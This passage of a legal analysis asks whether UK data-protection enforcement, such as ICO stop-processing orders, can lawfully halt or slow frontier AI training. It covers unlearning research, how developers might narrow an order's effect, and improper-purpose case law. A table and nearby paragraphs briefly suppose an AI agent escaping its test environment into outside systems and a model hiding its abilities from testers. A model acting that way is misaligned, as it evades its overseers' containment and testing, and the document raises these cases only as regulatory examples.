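These were settlements, so no court had to decide how far the power extends. The models were also small and specialised, and the companies could carry on their main business without them. Deleting a frontier model would destroy work worth hundreds of millions of dollars and cut off its users. A tribunal would ask why a milder remedy would not be enough. In 2025, in the biggest American settlement over training data, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of books, but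 it did not have to delete any models.

Deletion is also of little use once a developer has let others download the model. *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, published through the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, tells developers of such models to consider that they will not control how others use them, and suggests remedies including licence terms with effective safeguards. A licence might persuade a large company to delete its copy of Larkfield's model, but not someone who had downloaded it anonymously.

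If machine unlearning worked reliably, a developer could comply with an order by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from the person's data. Bourtoule and colleagues' *Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes one exact method, which is to divide the training data into parts and train a separate model on each. To remove one person's data, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it. A frontier model learns from all its training data together, so this method would require a different and probably worse design.

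Developers therefore rely on approximate methods, such as further training that discourages the model from producing the unwanted text. *MUSE* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on models with 7 billion parameters. Most reduced the model's ability to repeat the text, but they generally damaged its other abilities and worked poorly with large amounts of text or a series of requests. All but one left strong signs of whether the text had been in the training data.

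Unlearning may also leave the targeted knowledge in the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearned models before and after compression, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run by storing its internal numbers less precisely. The models showed 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before compression and 83% after it. The unlearning methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

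An output filter is cheaper and more predictable, and Larkfield could have one working within days. The information would remain in the model, but outsiders would find it much harder to extract if Larkfield kept the model on its own computers. A filter may be the best remedy Hannah could realistically get.

### Ways round the order

Developers could lawfully limit the effect of the order, most obviously by filtering personal data out of the training set. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, but deciding whether a page concerns a living UK resident is harder than recognising a page about pathogens.

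A cruder option is geographic exclusion, in which Larkfield could drop every account registered in the UK and every web address ending in .uk. This would be quick and would look like a serious effort to comply. But it would discard government guidance and medical advice that don't name anyone, while keeping British people's posts on American websites in the training data.

A temporary order might not delay the release by much, because Larkfield could leave the disputed data until later. On 1 March it has 12 trillion tokens left and trains on 0.2 trillion a day. If the ICO accepted an imperfect filter and let the run continue from the checkpoint, about 6.2 trillion tokens would remain after the broad removal, enough for 31 days. With a second pass through the same text, the run could finish on 30 April as planned. After the three months ended, Larkfield could train the model a little more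 on the pages it had left out, if it had found a lawful way to use them.

A non-urgent order would be even easier to defeat. Larkfield needs only half a day to process everything its UK users wrote, so it could finish processing the disputed posts and chats long before its reply to a preliminary notice was due.

Moving the run abroad would not help, since it is already in Texas. Larkfield could instead try to move the controller, by setting up a new American company to take all the decisions about training data. The ICO would look at who actually made those decisions. It told organisations in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* to consider how much control and influence they can actually exercise. If the same people in London were still choosing the data, a new contract would change little. But the order binds only the company that received it, so the ICO might have to investigate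 the new company and issue another notice, and the run could be over by then.

Larkfield could take its London staff off the next model. That might put the model's pretraining beyond the ICO's reach, at least until Larkfield built a product on the model for British users. But the company would lose the help of some good researchers, which could matter more to it than the order did.

A company under a stop-processing order could also start from another company's model, or train on text that such a model had written. It is unsettled whether it would then inherit the other company's breach. Osborne Clarke noted in January 2025 that the ICO had not addressed the question. The European Data Protection Board has addressed it, and expects a company that adopts a model to make an appropriate check on whether the model's developer broke the law. This is hard to do if the developer keeps its training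 data secret.

Open disobedience looks like the worst option, at least financially. If Larkfield had a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum fine would be £400 million, well above the $192 million cost of starting again. But starting again would put it 40 days behind its competitors. Arguing about the checkpoint would be more attractive than either, because the law is uncertain enough for Larkfield to have a respectable case, and training would continue unless the ICO or a court stopped it.

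## Whether data-protection powers may be used to slow AI for safety

Suppose Brackwell is training a much larger model than its previous ones, and government testers find that an early version could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Ministers want the training run stopped. Britain has no law specifically for halting the training of dangerous models, but the ICO can order a company to stop processing personal data, and Brackwell's training data includes some. Could the ICO use that power to stop the run?

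The Information Commissioner could order Brackwell to stop training on personal data only to deal with a breach of data-protection law, and only until Brackwell fixed the breach. If the virus was the real reason for the order, Brackwell would argue that the privacy complaint was a pretext and would have a good chance of getting the order overturned.

### A power has to serve its statute

A public body may use a power only for the purposes for which Parliament gave it. If it uses the power for something else, it acts for an improper purpose, and a court can quash the decision.

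The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *R v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries ex p. Padfield* (1968). Farmers in south-east England thought the Milk Marketing Board should pay them more for their milk because it cost less to transport. They asked the agriculture minister to refer their complaint to a committee of investigation. The minister refused, claiming "unfettered discretion" to do so. An official had earlier explained that if the committee upheld the complaint, people would expect the minister to act on it. The farmers won, and Lord Reid held that Parliament must have meant ministers to use the discretion to "promote the policy and objects of the Act", and that the courts decide what those are.

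A more recent case is closer to Brackwell's. Ministers had a power to issue guidance on running local government pension funds, and used it to tell the funds not to pursue investment policies contrary to British foreign or defence policy. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Palestine Solidarity Campaign Ltd and another)* (2020), Lord Wilson called this "an attempt to enforce the government's foreign and defence policies" and held that it went beyond the power. But the court split three to two, and the dissenting judges thought that the statute's purposes included the wider public interest and that ministers could therefore tell the funds to stay out of foreign policy.

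The full title of the *Data Protection Act 2018* refers to the "processing of information relating to individuals", and its rules concern how organisations collect, use and protect that information. A court would struggle to find in those rules a policy on what a computer program should be able to do.

Ministers might prefer to cite the Court of Appeal's *Schmidt v Home Office* (1968). The government thought Scientology was harmful but had no power to ban it, so it announced that it would take every step within its powers to curb Scientology's growth. One step was to refuse to extend the stays of foreign students at the Scientologists' college. Two American students objected that this was an improper use of immigration powers. Lord Denning accepted that a decision made "professedly for an authorised purpose, but in fact for a different purpose" would be unlawful. But the Home Secretary could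 use these particular powers for any purpose that seemed to be for the public good, and had been open about the aim.

The resemblance is obvious, since ministers would again be using the nearest available power against something they could not ban. But the ICO has no general power to act for the public good. It can't avoid this limit by relying directly on Article 58 of the UK GDPR, as Italy's regulator did with the EU version when it ordered OpenAI to stop. Section 115 of the Act, in *Part 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018), makes that power "exercisable only by giving an enforcement notice". Every British ban must therefore meet the conditions in section 149.

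### When officials have two reasons

Officials often have more than one reason for a decision, and the courts allow for this. In August 2013 David Miranda passed through Heathrow with encrypted files that Edward Snowden had taken from America's National Security Agency, including about 58,000 highly classified British documents. MI5 wanted to find out what Miranda was carrying and limit the damage. It asked the police to use their power to question travellers at ports, which exists to determine whether a person appears to be involved in terrorism.

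The police used a form to ask MI5 to confirm that this was the purpose of the stop. In its first two versions, MI5 entered "Not Applicable". An officer at Heathrow saw that this contradicted the request and had the form returned. In the third version, MI5 explained why releasing the files would count as terrorism under the statute, and the stop went ahead. Miranda's lawyers argued that the dominant purpose of the stop was to get the files for MI5.

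In *Miranda v Secretary of State for the Home Department & Ors* (2014), Lord Justice Laws set out the usual test in the High Court. A decision with two purposes is lawful if the permitted one is the "true and dominant purpose", even if the authority also gains an incidental advantage that the power does not cover, but unlawful if the permitted purpose is "a mere pretext". The court found that the police had acted for a permitted purpose. In *Miranda v SSHD* (2016), the Court of Appeal treated the test as uncontroversial and upheld the finding.

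Some judges have been stricter. In *Regina v Rochdale Metropolitan Borough Council, Ex parte Cromer Ring Mill Ltd*, decided in 1982, Mr Justice Forbes endorsed a textbook's view that to show a decision is unlawful because of irrelevant factors, it is enough "to prove that their influence was substantial", even if it was not dominant. In *Regina v Inner London Education Authority, ex parte Westminster City Council*, Mr Justice Glidewell held that a political purpose can taint a decision. The authority was entitled to inform Londoners about threatened cuts to its budget, but it had paid for an advertising campaign that was also meant to persuade them of its views.

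So the ICO would be fairly safe if it acted mainly to protect personal data, even if its officials were privately pleased about the delay. It would be in trouble if the virus was the main reason. If the virus was a substantial reason but not the main one, the result would depend on which test the court applied and whether the law allowed the ICO to consider the virus at all.

### Three orders against Brackwell

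The ICO's problems would differ depending on the order it made.

Suppose the ICO finds that Brackwell had no legal ground for training on its users' conversations, which make up 1% of the data, and lawfully bans their use. Brackwell removes the conversations overnight and carries on training. The model is as dangerous as before, because its knowledge of viruses did not come from those conversations. Brackwell can now ask the ICO to cancel the order, and the only question is whether the ban is still needed "to remedy the failure identified in the notice" (*Data Protection Act 2018*). The ICO can't refuse on the ground that the testers are still worried.

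Suppose the ICO bans all training until independent scientists confirm that the model can't help anyone make a virus. This order is unlawful whatever the motive, because the condition does nothing to remedy the misuse of the conversations. By contrast, when the ICO proposed a ban for Snap's chatbot, the condition was the risk assessment that Snap had failed to produce properly.

The third order is harder to judge. The ICO finds that Brackwell's scraped text contains thousands of statements about people's health and bans all use of scraped text. It could probably find a breach easily, since it has said that current training methods are hard to reconcile with the law. The order would also address that breach, and it might delay Brackwell for months. Here the outcome of the case could depend on the ICO's motive.

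Brackwell would have to prove the improper purpose, but the circumstances would help it. The order would have come days after an alarming safety test, and ten other developers, at least some of which also scrape the web, would have received no order. The ICO rarely issues enforcement notices and, according to Stephenson Harwood, issued only two under the UK GDPR in 2025/26. If emails then showed that officials had chosen the widest possible ban because it would take longest to comply with, the ICO would probably lose. The judge might well ask whether the ICO would have made the same order against a company with the same data and a harmless model.

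If a developer such as Brackwell trained only on material it could lawfully use, the ICO would have no breach to act on and could not issue any of these orders, however dangerous the model was.

### The ICO's objective and duties

Since the 2025 Act took effect, the ICO's principal objective under section 120A has been to secure "an appropriate level of protection for personal data" and to promote "public trust and confidence in the processing of personal data". In deciding what level of protection is appropriate, it has to consider the interests of the people the data is about, of controllers and of others, and "matters of general public interest".

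A minister could rightly argue that preventing an epidemic is a matter of general public interest. The ICO weighs such matters when deciding how well to protect personal data, but they do not give it a second objective of protecting the public from viruses.

Section 120B, in *Part 5 The Information Commissioner*, is more useful to the minister. The ICO must have regard to whichever of these it thinks relevant:

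- "the desirability of promoting innovation"
- the desirability of promoting competition
- the importance of preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime
- "the need to safeguard public security and national security"
- the fact that children need specific protection.

The fourth item matters for the stricter test on mixed purposes, because if Parliament has told the ICO to consider public security, Brackwell can't easily argue that public security is an irrelevant factor. The ICO could probably consider the testers' warning when deciding which of several genuine breaches to pursue first, or how much staff time to give the case. But a duty to have regard to something only affects how a body uses its existing powers, so the warning could not justify a wider or longer ban than the breach required.

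Brackwell could also draw arguments from the same list. The ICO would have to consider innovation and competition before banning anything, and a ban on one company's training would affect both. Privacy Laws & Business' *Will the UK's Data Bill weaken its GDPR core?* called the principal objective uncontroversial but said that the duties to promote innovation and competition had ended the consensus. Parliament kept these duties and those on crime and security, although Open Rights Group's *DUA Bill* had supported an attempt to remove them and objected to treating them as "competing objectives against the enforcement of data protection law".

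A separate duty, in section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015, requires regulators, including the ICO, to have regard to "the desirability of promoting economic growth", and in particular to act only when needed and proportionately. A regulator can satisfy this duty by considering growth seriously and then deciding that something else matters more. In practice the ICO takes growth seriously. Slaughter and May report that it has funding to design a scheme under which companies could test new ideas with temporary exemptions from some rules, although that would need a change in the law. The ICO would look inconsistent if it planned such exemptions but suddenly applied the rules at their strictest to one laboratory.

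### What ministers may ask the ICO to do

Article 52 of the UK GDPR requires the ICO to act with "complete independence" and to "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody", so a minister can't order it to stop Brackwell.

Ministers have previously wanted more control over the ICO. Open Rights Group's *The UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* warned that an earlier government's Bill would let the Secretary of State give the ICO instructions and interfere with its work. That Bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The 2025 Act revived much of it, but not the proposed power for ministers to set the regulator's strategic priorities.

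A minister may still write to the ICO, as two ministers did in January 2026 about AI innovation. In a letter about Brackwell, the minister could lawfully pass on the testers' findings and ask whether the company was complying with data-protection law, but the ICO would have to reach its own conclusion.

The courts tolerate considerable influence on a public body, as long as it isn't instructed what to decide. Transport for London once refused to carry a Christian group's advertisement on its buses, and the group claimed that the Mayor had wanted it banned to help his re-election. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the court found that the transport authority had made the decision itself, although the Mayor's wishes had strongly influenced it, and that the Mayor had not acted for that improper purpose. An ICO order might also survive strong influence from a minister. But the court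 did examine the Mayor's motive, and a minister who wanted to use privacy law to stop a virus would have a motive that the statute doesn't recognise.

The ICO should handle such a request as the police officers at Heathrow did. One of them said in evidence that the stop "remains a police power", so the police had to be satisfied that it was lawful even though MI5 had asked for it. The ICO would likewise have to find for itself that the company had broken the law. Its task would be harder than that of the police, who could question a traveller without any grounds for suspicion.

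An informal request avoids many of these difficulties. Meta stopped in 2024 because the ICO asked it to, and a company that agrees to stop has little reason to sue. But ministers can make such a request themselves, by telling Brackwell what the testers found and asking it to pause. The company is more likely to take them seriously if they give the real reason.

### The national security exemption

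Section 26 of the 2018 Act exempts personal data from many of the Act's rules when the exemption is "required for" safeguarding national security or for defence purposes. The exemption can cover most of the data-protection principles, people's rights and the ICO's enforcement powers, including enforcement notices.

Suppose the Ministry of Defence commissions Brackwell to train a model that analyses intercepted messages. Brackwell might not have to tell people it was using their data, because this could reveal whom the ministry was watching. It would still need a legal ground, since section 26 does not remove that requirement. But national security and defence are among the "recognised" legitimate interests in the 2025 Act, so Brackwell could skip the balancing test if the processing was necessary for those interests. Section 28 also relaxes the ban on using special category data for these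 purposes, as long as Brackwell has appropriate safeguards.

A Cabinet minister or one of the government's senior law officers can sign a certificate that is "conclusive evidence" that the exemption is required. Anyone the certificate directly affects can appeal to the tribunal, which can quash it if the minister did not have reasonable grounds. Such an appeal is hard to win, especially for someone who does not know that the government holds their data.

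The exemption applies only where it is "required", so Brackwell would have to justify it for each rule it wanted to avoid. If Brackwell also sold a chatbot to the public, it could not exempt the chatbot's training data just because the army was another customer.

The exemption seriously weakens privacy law as a safety measure. It can only lift the rules, so ministers can use it to protect a project but not to stop one. Military models and cyber weapons are among the systems that worry safety campaigners most, and they are also the easiest for a minister to put beyond the ICO's reach. A government could shield its own project while welcoming an ICO order against a commercial rival.

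### Safety failures that break data-protection law

The charge of pretext is much weaker when the dangerous behaviour is itself a data-protection failure. The clearest example is an AI agent that enters an outside system without permission, as in the cases the ICO asked developers about in 2026. If the outside system holds customers' records, an agent that reads them is processing personal data, probably without any legal ground.

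The ICO explains in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its work on agentic AI, that organisations remain responsible for an AI agent even if they "may seek to blame it for errors". Poireault quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson on the risks agents pose "if the guardrails aren't fit for purpose", a remark that a safety researcher could also have made.

An order in such a case could do good. The ICO might forbid Brackwell from testing agents on internet-connected machines until it had working controls to keep them inside the test environment. A safety regulator would probably demand the same. The order would not be a pretext, because the escape caused the breach and better containment would remedy it.

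The overlap is patchy, though:

| Danger | Is there a data-protection failure? | What could the ICO order? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a system that holds customer records | Very probably | Better containment before further tests |
| A chatbot reveals patients' diagnoses | Yes | Removal of the records, or a filter |
| Poor security lets thieves steal the model | Only if the model contains personal data, or the thieves could take some with it | Better security |
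| An agent shuts down a factory's control system | Only if personal data is involved | Usually nothing |
| A model helps someone make a virus | No | Nothing |
| A model hides its abilities from its testers | No | Nothing |

The third row could become important because safety researchers have long worried that criminals or hostile states will steal powerful models. If a model contains personal data, its developer's duty to keep that data secure covers the model itself, and the ICO could order stronger protection against theft. A developer that insists its model contains no personal data may avoid this duty, which makes the dispute over that question more important.

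Lawyers could try to bring the virus within the Act through the rules on risk assessment. The assessment has to cover risks to people's "rights and freedoms", and a recital to the GDPR lists physical damage among the possible harms. Lawyers could argue that Brackwell's assessment should have covered the risk of deaths, because its training on personal data produces a model that could kill people.

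The argument that data-protection powers may be used to slow AI for safety is probably wrong. Data-protection law concerns harm that results from processing personal data, such as a stalker finding a victim's address. A model that learned virology from textbooks would be just as dangerous if Brackwell had never collected customers' names. Even if the argument succeeded, the remedy would be a better assessment, and Snap produced one within weeks.

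### Arguments for and against a privacy brake

The most persuasive argument for using the power is that if developers are breaking data-protection law, the ICO needs no further reason to enforce it. A company can't defend a breach by pointing out that other people want it stopped for other reasons. A council does nothing wrong by closing a restaurant over rats, even if the neighbours are also glad to be rid of the noise. On this view, the ICO's past leniency is the anomaly, and a developer that complains of selective enforcement is only objecting to the end of that leniency.

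This argument justifies an order that deals with the breach, and perhaps a tougher one than the ICO has been willing to make, but it can't justify adding a few months because of the virus. It also works best if the ICO treats developers with similar breaches alike, which would mean acting against much of the industry. Ministers worried about one model may not want that.

Some campaigners have argued openly from both privacy and safety. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American group, asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models, describing GPT-4 as a risk to privacy and public safety. Its president, Marc Rotenberg, had also signed that month's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. The FTC opened an investigation but did not order a halt. The FTC is a consumer protection agency, and its remit to act against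 unfair and deceptive practices is wider than the ICO's. In 2024 the Open Rights Group asked the ICO to halt Meta's training, but its reasons concerned privacy and consent.

The ICO has been cautious about the limits of its role. Its work on agentic AI mentions "collective disempowerment", the fear that people will gradually lose control over their own affairs to machines. The ICO promises to work with others to understand where data protection "touches upon" such issues, but does not claim the power to prevent them.

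Ministers appear to favour speeding up AI adoption over using privacy law to slow it. In the UK Government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), a call for evidence that closed in September, they said they aim to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. They asked where data rules create needless barriers and whether "more fundamental reform" is needed. They also asked whether other regulatory frameworks "may be better suited" to highly advanced AI, including agents, and how organisations control an agent that acts with delegated authority. These questions leave room for a law that deals with dangerous systems directly. They also suggest that Parliament may loosen the privacy law that some people rely on to restrain AI.

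### What a pretext would cost

If data protection were a pretext, the ICO's lawyers would struggle to explain why an urgent order could not wait. The real reason would be the virus, but the ICO's own draft test for urgency concerns serious damage or distress to people from the data-protection breach. Relying on the virus would also help to prove Brackwell's case about purpose, so the testers' evidence, the best the government had, would be almost useless in court. Without it, the lawyers would have to argue that some old conversations had recently become urgent.

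Losing might also increase the danger, because Brackwell would resume training with a judgment in its favour and could dismiss the next warning as another political manoeuvre.

The ICO would lose trust that it needs for its ordinary work, because its supervision of AI developers depends on companies volunteering information. The AI Security Institute also relies on companies' cooperation to test their models before release. If a safety finding became the basis for a privacy order, companies would have a reason to share less with both. The EU lets personal data flow freely to Britain partly because the British regulator is independent, so an order arranged by ministers could also lead the EU to question that arrangement.

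The ICO has no particular expertise in viruses and would have few resources to spare for this dispute. It received 76,743 data-protection complaints in 2025/26, almost double the previous year's number, and answered only 27.4% of them within 90 days.

If ministers believed that Brackwell's model was an immediate threat to life, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would be a more suitable place to start. It allows them to make emergency regulations when an event or situation threatens serious damage to human welfare, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days at most unless ministers make new ones. Using the Act against an AI company would be drastic, and lawyers could argue at length about whether a half-trained model counts as an emergency, but the argument would be about the virus rather than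 personal data.

A privacy order would focus attention on the wrong problem. Brackwell's engineers would spend the following weeks on the search it required, for names, medical details and old conversations. They could comply fully without testing what information the model can provide about viruses. The order would also let them continue the reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which may do more than anyone's old posts to make the model capable.
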